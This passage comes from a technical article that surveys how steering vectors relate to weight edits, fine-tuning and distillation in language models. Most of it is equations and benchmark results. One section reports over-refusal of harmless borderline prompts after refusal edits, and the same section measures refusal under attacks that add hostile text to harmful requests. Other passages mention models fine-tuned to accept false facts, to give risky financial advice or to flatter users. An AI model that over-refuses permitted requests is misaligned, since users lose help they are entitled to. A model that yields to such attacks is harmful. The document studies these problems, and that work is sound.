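$$\Delta W = \frac{v k^\top}{k^\top k}, \qquad \Delta W x = \frac{k^\top x}{k^\top k}\, v.$$

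With the key $(1,0)$ and the vector $(0,2)$, the change works as follows.

| Input | Overlap with the key | Shift in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, −2) |

The key acts as a gate, but a leaky one. The input $(0.5, 0.9)$ points more along the second axis than the first, but it still gets half the shift. The gate has no threshold below which it switches the vector off, and an input opposite to the key gets the opposite shift. The ROME update also has this form, but it adjusts the gate to protect common inputs. A bias is the special case in which the key is an extra input that always equals 1.

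The inputs to $W$ therefore limit how selective such an edit can be. If business letters and casual chats produce similar inputs at that layer, a rank-one change can't make only the letters more formal.

### When both changes are small

Fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, including those before the nonlinear step, so its effect on the activations is harder to calculate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, calculated it for small changes. In most recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, two matrices $G$ and $U$ produce the input to $W$:

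$$k = \varphi(Gh) \odot Uh,$$

where $h$ is the input to the MLP block, $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If steering shifts $h$ by a small $\Delta h$, the block's output changes by approximately

$$W\big[\varphi'(Gh) \odot Uh \odot (G\,\Delta h) + \varphi(Gh) \odot (U\,\Delta h)\big].$$

If fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly instead, the output changes by approximately

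$$\Delta W\,k + W\big[\varphi'(Gh) \odot Uh \odot (\Delta G\,h) + \varphi(Gh) \odot (\Delta U\,h)\big].$$

The brackets have the same form, with $G\,\Delta h$ in one and $\Delta G\,h$ in the other. The extra term, $\Delta W\,k$, is a shift that depends on the input, as in the rank-one example. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP block can account for weight updates that steering before it cannot.

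This equivalence is limited. To copy a weight update by steering before the block, a single $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $G\,\Delta h = \Delta G\,h$ and $U\,\Delta h = \Delta U\,h$. Since $G$ and $U$ usually have several times more rows than columns, there is generally no such $\Delta h$. Steering after the block avoids this, but the required shift still varies with the input, so one constant vector is not enough. Both formulas also omit terms that grow with the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error.

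Adila and colleagues prefer to steer at the end of the layer, after the model adds the MLP output to the residual stream. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP output made up only 40% to 70% of the layer's output by magnitude. At the end of the layer, the shift that exactly reproduces a fine-tuned model is the fine-tuned activation minus the original one. This shift is useful in practice only if a simple function of the activation can approximate it.

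Researchers trained a small linear adapter at every layer to compute a shift from the current activation. The adapters had at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the full model. On six benchmarks of reasoning and question answering, their average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. With one constant vector per layer instead, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. The gap was largest on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists, where Qwen3 4B scored 77.1% after full fine-tuning and 65.3% with constant vectors.

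Constant vectors can do much of what fine-tuning does on these tasks, and most of the rest seems to need a shift that depends on the input. But similar accuracy doesn't mean the two models compute the same thing. Adila and colleagues also trained the adapters and vectors on the ordinary fine-tuning loss, a token-level target, so their results show how much a shift can achieve when it is trained to produce the right words. One should expect less from a difference in means.

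Even without the restriction to small changes, the two kinds of edit can do different things. Take a one-dimensional layer that computes $x + \max(x, 0)$, so that $-1$ gives $-1$ and $1$ gives $2$. Suppose the outputs should be $-2$ and $2$. Changing the output weight of the MLP part, $\max(x, 0)$, can't change the first output, because that part is zero when $x = -1$. Doubling the layer's whole output fixes the first output but turns the second into $4$. Setting the MLP part to zero and then doubling the layer's output gives both desired values. Adila and colleagues therefore trained weights and adapters together, and forced them to write in different directions because otherwise they learned much the same thing. The combination scored best or tied for best in only five of nine comparisons.

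### From weights back to a vector

The conversion can also go the other way. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a model that someone has already fine-tuned and look for a steering vector that has the same effect. They multiply the weight change $\Delta W$ by a strength $s$, so that $s = 0$ gives the original model and $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one. For a prompt $x$, the activation at a given layer is approximately

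$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x, 0).$$

The derivative differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over many prompts and use the average as the steering vector.

This introduces two errors. The first comes from the curvature of $h$ as $s$ increases. Kunda and colleagues show that it is at most proportional to $s^2$ and the size of the second derivatives, but this bound may not be small because the fine-tuned model corresponds to $s = 1$. The second error comes from averaging over prompts. In the rank-one example, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.9)$ should get shifts of $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$. Averaging keeps the direction of the shift but removes the gate, so both inputs get $(0,1.5)$, which is wrong by 0.5 for each.

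Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. They trained a LoRA adapter for each style on about 10,000 examples, converted the adapters to vectors, and steered at one layer towards every combination of the styles. The table shows how often the output had a requested style, averaged over the three styles.

| Source of the vector | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B |
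|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 24.5% | 31.6% | 26.2% |
| Best existing steering method | 25.4% | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Weight changes, simply added | 55.4% | 40.7% | 31.8% |
| Weight changes, merged with corrections | 64.7% | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The corrections in the last row are extra low-rank terms, which Kunda and colleagues fitted partly to reduce the two errors. The method performed much better than the alternatives on Qwen but only slightly better on Gemma, where its outputs almost never contained the elaborate analogies. Averaged over the three models, adding the weight changes themselves produced the requested style 78.2% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the vectors made from them. Some of that difference may be because the vectors were applied at a single layer, while the adapters changed every layer.

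Adding weight changes in this way is called task arithmetic. An editor can add a multiple of the change to strengthen a behaviour, or subtract one to suppress it, without computing any activations. Contrastive weight steering applies the idea behind difference in means to the weights. The editor fine-tunes one copy of the model on formal replies and another on casual ones, then subtracts the second set of weights from the first. Whatever both copies learned, such as the topics of the questions, should largely cancel. Both methods get their directions from ordinary fine-tuning, so the loss is on tokens.

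### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can unintentionally create something like a steering vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, for instance to treat false claims about baking as true or to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and, for each of the first five token positions, averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts. If fine-tuning had changed only how the models handled the trained topic, this average should have contained little information about that topic.

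When the researchers steered a fine-tuned model with the activation difference, it wrote text resembling its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests. They also gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out what a model had been fine-tuned for. With these results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had fifty questions but no activation differences.

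Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant shift towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and the data includes no other text on which the shift would raise the loss. To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's activations and replaced the component along the difference with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. The loss on unrelated text fell in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the shift is overfitting, but rose slightly in Gemma, where replacing other directions also did some damage.

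Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated example for every ten, but Llama 3.2 1B also learned the intended false facts less well. Fine-tuning for general chat left little or no trace, so the result applies to narrow training. Most model edits are narrow, so a constant shift is a plausible side effect of editing with a token-level target.

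### Strengthening what components already write

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert a steering vector to weights without any training. For each layer, they compute a difference in means between the block outputs for replies that show a behaviour and for replies that do not. They then make a rank-one change to individual attention heads and MLP neurons:

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, \hat v_i\, \hat k_i^\top, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top v_i}{\lVert W_i^\top v_i\rVert}.$$

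Here $W_i$ is the matrix through which component $i$ writes to the residual stream, $\hat v_i$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the edit. The key $\hat k_i$ is the input direction to which the component already responds most strongly along $v_i$. Substituting it gives

$$W_i + \Delta W_i = \Big(I + \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v_i\rVert}\, \hat v_i \hat v_i^\top\Big) W_i,$$

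so the edit is a linear map folded into the matrix, like the one that doubled formality. It multiplies whatever the component already writes along the vector. If a head writes towards refusal on harmful prompts and away from it on harmless ones, a positive $\lambda_i$ strengthens both tendencies. Adding a constant vector would instead push both kinds of prompt towards refusal.

The size of each edit depends on $g_i$, the cosine similarity between the vector and the component's output for an average input. Components with a similarity below a threshold $t$ stay unchanged:

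$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - t,\, 0)}{r}.$$

With $t = 0.2$ and $r = 0.3$, a component with a similarity of 0.5 gets $\lambda_i = 1$, one with 0.1 gets 0, and one with −0.3 gets −0.33, which weakens that component's contribution. Both the directions and the sizes of the edit come from activations, so the edit has a representation-level target. Sun and colleagues chose the settings by how well the edited models behaved on separate validation data, so the edit also depends partly on output text.

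They used the method to strengthen refusal under two attacks that add hostile text to a harmful request. Each cell below gives the refusal rate, then the average accuracy on three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and common sense. For each model, the steering column shows the reported setting with the most refusals.

| Model | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9% / 35.5% | 87.5% / 16.0% | 88.2% / 28.0% |
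| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6% / 51.8% | 79.4% / 37.9% | 97.0% / 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% / 76.6% | 85.4% / 76.0% | 98.2% / 76.0% |

The edit barely reduced accuracy in Qwen, but in the 70B Llama model it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 48.3% to 26.9%. A weaker steering setting kept the Llama model's average accuracy at 48.1%, with a refusal rate of 78.9%, so the better method for that model depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

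After the edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 66.4% of harmless prompts chosen to look borderline, up from 60.1%. Ordinary steering led to about the same over-refusal (65.8%), but its refusal rate under attack was only 60.5%. The edited model therefore seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than a model steered with a constant vector, as one would expect if the edit amplifies distinctions that the model already makes.

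An ablation gives more direct evidence that the key matters. When Sun and colleagues replaced the key with the component's average input, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about as often, at 87.9%, but its accuracy fell to 21.8%. When they left out the threshold and edited every component, the model refused almost nothing and its accuracy fell to 6.3%.

The same method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA from 40.3% to 53.1%, while average accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. The largest edits for refusal and truthfulness were in a few attention heads, whereas the edits for shortening a model's reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers.

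Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the replies they had used to compute the vectors. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more requests, but often these included harmless ones. This comparison favours the vector, because the fine-tuning dataset was small and contained only examples of the desired behaviour. A token-level edit trained on both refusals and helpful answers would have been a stronger baseline.

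### Protecting other inputs

Steer2Edit limits side effects by changing few components. Another approach is to choose a gate that stays closed for inputs the editor wants to protect. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this for factual edits. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and allows only weight changes that leave the layer's outputs for those keys unchanged.

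Their method finds the directions in which the protected keys have almost no extent. These are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues close to zero. With them as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ projects any vector onto the null space, the set of directions at right angles to every protected key. For any change $\Delta$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the outputs for the protected keys stay the same.

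In two dimensions, suppose the editor wants to shift the output for the key $(0.5, 0.9)$ by $(0,2)$ and protect the input $(0,1)$. An ordinary rank-one change would shift the output for the protected input by $(0, 1.70)$. The projection removes the second coordinate from the gate, and the change becomes

$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new key now gets its full shift of $(0,2)$, and the protected input gets none. But the unprotected input $(1,0)$ gets a shift of $(0,4)$, compared with $(0,0.94)$ from the ordinary change. When the new key overlaps heavily with the protected keys, the gate must respond more strongly to the part of the new key that doesn't overlap.

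AlphaEdit restrains this with a penalty on the size of the change, and adds another term for facts from earlier edits. If $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and their target outputs, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, it minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2.$$

This loss is on activations, but the target outputs $V_1$ come from the same search as in ROME and MEMIT, which looks for vectors that make the target word likely. The edit as a whole therefore still has a token-level target.

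Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edit prompts and 94.2% of the paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Specificity fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's guarantee applies only to the sampled keys, not to everything the model knows, and even for those keys it is approximate because the method counts any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero.

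Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores but found that success fell to around 49% after 5,000 edits in all four models they tested. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so 49% is about chance. They suggest that the null space may fill up, but that would not explain why GPT-J recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits. They leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, which might come from the edits or from a fault in the published code.

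How well the method works also depends on the architecture. In Gemma-2-2B, edits succeeded only 45.3% of the time, probably because this model rescales the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. The rescaling changes the size of a shift that was correct at $W$, so any method that writes a vector through $W$ has to account for it.

Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit to refusal, using activations from harmful prompts as keys, MLP outputs from refusals as target values, and harmless prompts as protected inputs. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate under attack barely changed, from 49.9% to 50.3%. They think the null-space constraint was too restrictive. Editing just one MLP layer could also explain the result, since their successful refusal edits were mostly in attention heads, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

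### Training a model to imitate its steered copy

An editor can also use gradient descent to find the weight change. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury et al., 2026) uses a steered copy of the model as the teacher and an unsteered copy as the student. The student writes a response, and training reduces the KL divergence from the teacher's next-token probabilities to the student's at every token. After training, the student works without the vector.

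The steering vector helps produce the training target, but the target is token-level and doesn't contain the vector either. In the formality example, steering with a strength of 1 raised the probability of "Hello" over "Hey" from 27% to 73%. The KL divergence between these predictions is about 0.46, and training lowers it by moving the student towards 73%. The loss only compares probabilities, so the student's activations may move along the steering vector or in some other way.

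The teacher's signal contains much more information than a single written answer, because it gives a probability for every word at every position. The teacher scores text that the student wrote, so training covers the states the student actually reaches, which training on fixed answers often fails to do.

Lu and colleagues applied this to mathematical reasoning. They let each model attempt 512 problems four times and computed the difference in means between successful attempts, which reached the right answer within a length limit, and unsuccessful ones. When DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B continued partly written unsuccessful attempts, steering with this vector raised its success rate from 26.6% to 66.0%. After distillation, the unsteered student averaged 71.9% on four competition benchmarks, compared with 67.6% for the original model. Across five models, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 4.7 percentage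 points.

Fine-tuning on reference solutions lowered the average score of four of the five models. But most of the steered teacher's advantage over fine-tuning seems to come from training on the student's own text. A similar method, in which the teacher is given a reference solution instead of being steered, scored 69.0% on the DeepSeek model. Across the five models, steering the teacher scored between 0.1 and 2.9 points higher than that method.

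### Steering during training to keep a trait out

Steering can also prevent a change to the weights. Fine-tuning sometimes gives a model an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, because the training data happen to show it. In 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent such traits. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), researchers prompt a model to answer questions with and without the trait, and another model checks the answers. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two sets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the process can start from just a description of the trait in ordinary language.

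One use of these vectors is preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains that the vector constantly supplies the trait during training, so there is less pressure on the weights to move in that direction.

In a simplified model with one number, suppose the trait appears in the training data at level 2, steering supplies $c$, and training shifts the weights by $w$ to minimise $(w + c - 2)^2$. Without steering, training ends at $w = 2$, so the model acquires the trait. With $c = 2$, the loss is already zero at $w = 0$, so the weights don't change and the trait disappears when the steering stops. With $c = 3$, training ends at $w = -1$, and the finished model has less of the trait than it started with. The steering strength therefore has to match the level of the trait in the data. A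 constant vector also cannot replace a shift that depends on the prompt, so the model could still learn to flatter users on some topics and not others.

Preventative steering uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss on tokens. The vector changes the activations from which the model predicts those tokens, but no term in the loss depends directly on activations. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning also uses the ordinary loss, and removes the unwanted directions from the activations during training so that the model cannot use them to fit the data. Minder and colleagues tested it as a way to reduce the traces of narrow fine-tuning and found that it had limited effect.

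According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), earlier work on persona vectors favoured preventative steering because the models kept more of their capabilities, but did not measure how it affected refusal. Side effects on refusal are plausible because a model might become less sycophantic partly by disagreeing with users more readily, and the sycophancy vector could overlap with a refusal vector. The paper looks for such effects with sycophancy and hallucination vectors in three Qwen and Llama models.

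### Further training after the edit

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested whether later fine-tuning removes a steering vector from the weights, measuring the edit and the behaviour separately. The researchers wrote a steering direction into the weight matrices, fine-tuned the model, and checked how far the matrices had returned to their original strength along that direction. The matrices had recovered 0.4% of that strength on average and no more than 2% in any run, but in some runs the behaviour had largely reverted.

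Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes were almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071. In effect, the model learned to behave differently with the edit still in place. Someone who inspects only the weights could therefore conclude that an edit has survived when most of its effect on behaviour is gone.

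## Why might a representation-level target hold where a token target fails?

An edit holds if it also works in situations its training examples did not cover, such as a new wording, a long reply or a later round of fine-tuning. An activation target might do better at this than a token-level one for several reasons, though some of them could be wrong. Its gradient doesn't shrink when the next word is already likely. One internal state can lead to many different wordings. Averaging activations over prompts removes the wording of any single prompt. A vector also fixes thousands of numbers rather than a single choice of word.

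### A gradient that ignores the next word

The simplest activation loss is the squared distance between the current activation $h$ and a target $h^*$. Its gradient at the activation is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\lVert h-h^*\rVert^2 = 2(h-h^*),$$

which depends only on how far the activation still has to move. With cross-entropy, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues point out in *GAW-PO* (2026), the absolute values of the gradient over all the token scores add up to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the correct token's probability.

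Suppose the activation is 3 units from its target at the first word of a refusal, and also at a much later word.

| Position | Probability of the target word | Token gradient | Activation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.02 | 1.96 | 6 |
| Late word | 0.98 | 0.04 | 6 |
| Late word, activation already at its target | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 |

The two gradients have different units, so values can only be compared within a column. From the first word to the late word, the token gradient falls by a factor of 49, while the activation gradient stays the same.

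The last row is a problem for the argument. A base model that has begun a refusal usually continues it, so its activations may already be close to those of a refusing model, in which case the activation loss, like the token loss, has little effect. The activation loss only has an advantage where the next word is predictable but the internal state is wrong. It is easier to apply to a partly written harmful answer, though, because an editor can set an activation target at every token of that answer, including words like "the", while a token-level target needs a written refusal that starts from each of those points.

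The token gradient also fades less in practice than in this example. Lyu and colleagues measured a probability of about 0.5 for late tokens, which gives a gradient of 1, about half the value for the first word. A simple token-level remedy is to divide each token's gradient by $2(1-p)$. Dutulescu and colleagues do this when computing which way a whole preferred response pushes the model's weights, so that a few surprising words don't dominate the result. An editor could weight the training loss in a similar way, with a cap on the loss weights, which would otherwise grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

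*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a second reason why training concentrates on early tokens. Early positions influence all later predictions, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the last position receives gradient only from its own term. An activation target would not remove this imbalance, because its gradient also flows back through attention to earlier positions.

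### One state, many wordings

A model that is about to refuse could begin with "I can't help", "Sorry" or "That would be dangerous". A token target covers one of these openings, but a change to the model's internal state before the opening could affect all of them. Attention can also carry information from that state to later positions, so the change can affect more than the next word.

An experiment in *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) comes close to isolating the choice of target. The researchers took words that their models split into several tokens, such as "palatable", added a single new token for each, and trained only that token's input vector. One version used the ordinary next-token loss on short texts containing the word. Another trained the vector so that the last-layer activations at later positions matched those the model produced with the original tokens.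 This second loss covered only positions that could attend to the new token, so it directly measured the token's influence on the rest of the text.

The scores are averages on biomedical benchmarks, where the models scored 66.5 with their original tokens.

| What the new vector had to reproduce | Score |
|---|---|
| The next token in the text | 63.0 |
| The original model's output probabilities | 63.9 |
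| The original model's scores before the softmax | 64.5 |
| The original model's last-layer activations | 64.6 |

The activation target did best, but matching the output scores did almost as well. Dobler and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the scores are little more than a linear projection of the last-layer activation. A last-layer target is therefore almost a token-level target, though much more detailed than a single word. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performance declined slightly as the target layer got closer to the last one, perhaps because the last layer is too specialised for predicting the next token. This is weak evidence that a middle layer makes a better target.

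The activation target's advantage over the next-token loss was much larger when the models had to define the new words. In seven of the eight models, training with the activation target produced correct definitions 85% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the next-token loss. In the eighth, Llama 3.2 3B, it produced none, because the new vector grew so large that the model kept writing the new token. This model uses the same vectors for reading and writing tokens, and the activation loss placed no limit on how often the model wrote the new one. Adding a next-token loss fixed the problem.

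An activation target can also have the same faults as a token-level one. ROME and MEMIT find their target activations by minimizing a loss on the target word, so those activations may encode "write this word" and little else. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that such edits can act as "localized logit switches", which change the output scores without repairing the computation behind them. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) avoids this search by writing differences in means into the weights.

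A difference in means can also have this fault. If most correct answers in a test are "True", a vector that simply favours "True" will raise accuracy. The *Semantic Specificity* paper proposes checking for this on related tasks that use the same answer labels and that the model could already solve. If performance on those tasks collapses, the vector was simply favouring a label.

The exact words in the loss may matter less than this suggests. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses the curvature of a word loss to clean up steering vectors. For sycophancy in a Llama model, replacing the single target word with six to eight words on each side of the contrast changed the honesty score from 0.85 to 0.83. The researchers attribute the similar scores to the later layers, which determine most of the curvature whatever the target words are. The test covered one behaviour in one model,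 and all the words represented the same contrast, so using more of them would not remove a shortcut they share.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each prompt's activation is a shared part plus a part that depends on its wording, and the wording parts are independent with a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate. Averaging over 4 prompts reduces the wording part's standard deviation to 1, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 0.2. Averaging doesn't remove anything all the prompts share, such as the harmfulness mixed into refusal vectors.

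This is not a special property of activations. For $N$ targets $h_i^*$ with average $\bar h^*$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h-h_i^*\rVert^2 = N\lVert h-\bar h^*\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

so training towards the average has the same effect as training towards every target at once. Cross-entropy averages too, as in the earlier example of "help" and "assist". The benefit might therefore come from using varied prompts, whichever loss one trains on.

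Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*. They trained small LoRA modules to store the contents of a document. The teacher was the original model with the document in its prompt. The student was the same model with the module but without the document, and it was trained to match the teacher's output probabilities and its activations at every layer. They compared this with next-token training on several kinds of generated text. The table shows accuracy on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test.

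| Training text | Next-token loss | Outputs and activations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 32.1% | 38.3% | 6.2 |
| Questions and answers | 33.1% | 39.2% | 6.1 |
| Texts about how entities relate | 35.0% | 39.4% | 4.4 |
| All three | 36.6% | 40.0% | 3.4 |

More varied text helped the next-token loss more, which closed nearly half of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from the activations or from the teacher's output probabilities.

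A token-level target probably needs extra prompts with different correct answers, since Zhang and colleagues found that paraphrases with the same answer made overfitting worse.

### How many numbers the target fixes

In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, naming one token takes about 17 bits, storing an activation at 32 bits per number takes about 131,000, and storing a full set of output probabilities takes about 4 million. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) counts the teacher's signal this way, and adds an activation loss when teacher and student have different tokens and full probabilities are unavailable. These counts measure storage, not independent information. The 128,000 probabilities can't contain more information than the last activation, because they are a function of its 4,096 numbers.

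A training target can be much richer than a single word without using internal activations. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compared LoRA modules trained on a teacher's output probabilities with modules trained on the words the teacher had written, holding everything else fixed. The modules trained on probabilities scored 3.7 points higher on average over five datasets.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have very similar output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, but dissimilar internal representations. This is possible because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. If a token's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, its logit drops by 6.9 relative to the others, but the divergence changes by less than 0.00001.

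Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, examined how much this matters. If two models' outputs match exactly, and their representations are varied enough, then their last-layer activations must be the same up to an invertible linear map. When the match is only approximate and no probability is below $\tau$,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}},$$

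where $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is the average squared distance between the models' scores. With $\tau = 0.00001$ and a KL divergence of 0.01, the squared distance could be as large as about 530,000, so the bound is useless for a language model.

They then trained image classifiers to imitate a teacher that recognised birds and also represented attributes such as crest colour. Students trained with KL divergence classified the birds well, but a linear classifier reading the attributes from their activations barely beat chance. With students trained to match the teacher's scores directly, the linear classifier came within 17 percentage points of its result on the teacher. Matching scores is also an output-level target, so preserving the internal structure did not require an activation target. The theory covers only the last layer, and the experiments used images and synthetic data, so the findings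 may not apply to the middle layers of a language model.

An activation target can also fail to remove the old answer. Suppose the old answer corresponds to the activation $(4, 0)$ and the target is $(0, 3)$. An edit that reaches $(0.1, 3)$ reduces the squared distance to the target from 25 to 0.01, but the first coordinate still contains some of the old signal. If further training causes a later layer to multiply that coordinate by 40, the signal returns to its original size. Even if the edit matches the target exactly at one layer, the old answer may still be recoverable from earlier layers or other token positions. The loss also penalizes errors of the same size equally, although later layers may be far more sensitive to some of them.

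A target built on one steering vector may also fix only one number, the component along the vector, and leave the other 4,095 free. Anything that later changes that component could undo the edit. Fixing all 4,096 numbers would be a poor solution, because they also represent the topic, the language and the user's question, which the edit should not change.

### Evidence from distillation

Knowledge distillation studies provide the most direct comparisons between matching activations and matching outputs, but they mostly measure accuracy, not robustness. In an ablation on stories from NarrativeQA, Caccia and colleagues found that matching activations alone produced the lowest overlap with reference answers.

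| What the student matched | Score |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 18.8 |
| Output probabilities only | 21.7 |
| Both | 23.1 |

With a second module trained to answer questions, matching both activations and outputs scored 32.3, the same as matching outputs alone. So matching activations seems to help, but mostly when the model has had no separate training in using the stored knowledge.

Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, found even less benefit. They trained models of 123 million and 735 million parameters from scratch to imitate a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher, and gave every method the same compute. Matching a middle layer and then the outputs slightly improved next-token prediction at every shared setting, mostly where output matching alone did badly. It gave no consistent gain on other benchmarks.

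They suggest that earlier studies found larger gains partly because they tuned the output-matching baseline less carefully and ignored the extra computation. Many of those studies also differed by starting from trained models, whose activations already had a stable meaning. Model editing starts from a trained model too, so the negative result may not apply to it.

A comparison in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) is closer to editing in this respect. Its students were copies of selected layers from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B teacher. At 9, 18 and 24 layers, students trained to match the teacher's activations as well as its outputs scored 2–3% higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, than those trained to match outputs alone.

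Such gains may not come from what particular layers represent. *DistillLens* (2026), which translates middle-layer activations into word probabilities before matching them, reports gains whichever layers it uses. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also concludes that the choice of layers matters little. If the benefit came from copying a specific internal state, the choice of layer should matter more, as it does for steering vectors. The extra loss may instead help training in a more general way.

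A student model can also learn from a teacher's internal information through an output target. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) builds on evidence that models can encode correct answers internally and still output wrong ones. Its method trains a probe on the teacher's activations, then trains the student on the probe's answer probabilities, so the student doesn't have to match the activations themselves.

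### Telling the explanations apart

A fair experiment would change only the target and keep the same prompts, the same set of edited weights and the same edit strength on the training prompts. It would then test new wordings, long replies and the effect of further training, where the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
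| Late words give too little gradient | Give late words more weight in the token loss | The token loss catches up, mainly on long replies |
| Later positions read the edited state | Edit the state at the prompt, then block attention to it from the reply | The edit works on new wordings until attention is blocked |
| Averaging isolates the behaviour | Increase the number of varied prompts for both losses | The activation target's lead grows |
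| Varied prompts are what matters | The same experiment | Both improve and the lead shrinks |
| The target fixes more numbers | Match all output scores, or only part of the activation | Matching scores does as well as matching activations, and partial targets do worse |
| Word losses choose bad activations | Compare a vector found with a word loss to a difference in means | The first fails more often on negated and multi-hop questions |

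If leftover signals like the one in the $(0.1, 3)$ example bring old behaviour back, then a measure that weights each leftover by its effect on later layers should be better than the plain distance to the target at predicting how quickly fine-tuning restores that behaviour.

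## Do representation-level targets make factual edits more robust?

Methods with activation targets have clearly beaten ROME on some robustness tests, especially when a prompt casts doubt on the edited fact. But most of these methods also use many more prompts, act only when a detector fires, and change activations at run time instead of changing the weights. These differences probably explain much of the advantage. In an ablation of Learn the Inference, the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a constraint on activations did little by itself.

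### How SAKE edits a fact

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact as a large set of prompts instead of a single one. For example, an editor might want a model to say that Gazi University's headquarters is in Glasgow instead of Ankara. A language model first writes about 100 paraphrases of the original prompt, each worded so that the answer should come next. It can also write prompts that test implications of the edit, such as which country the headquarters is in.

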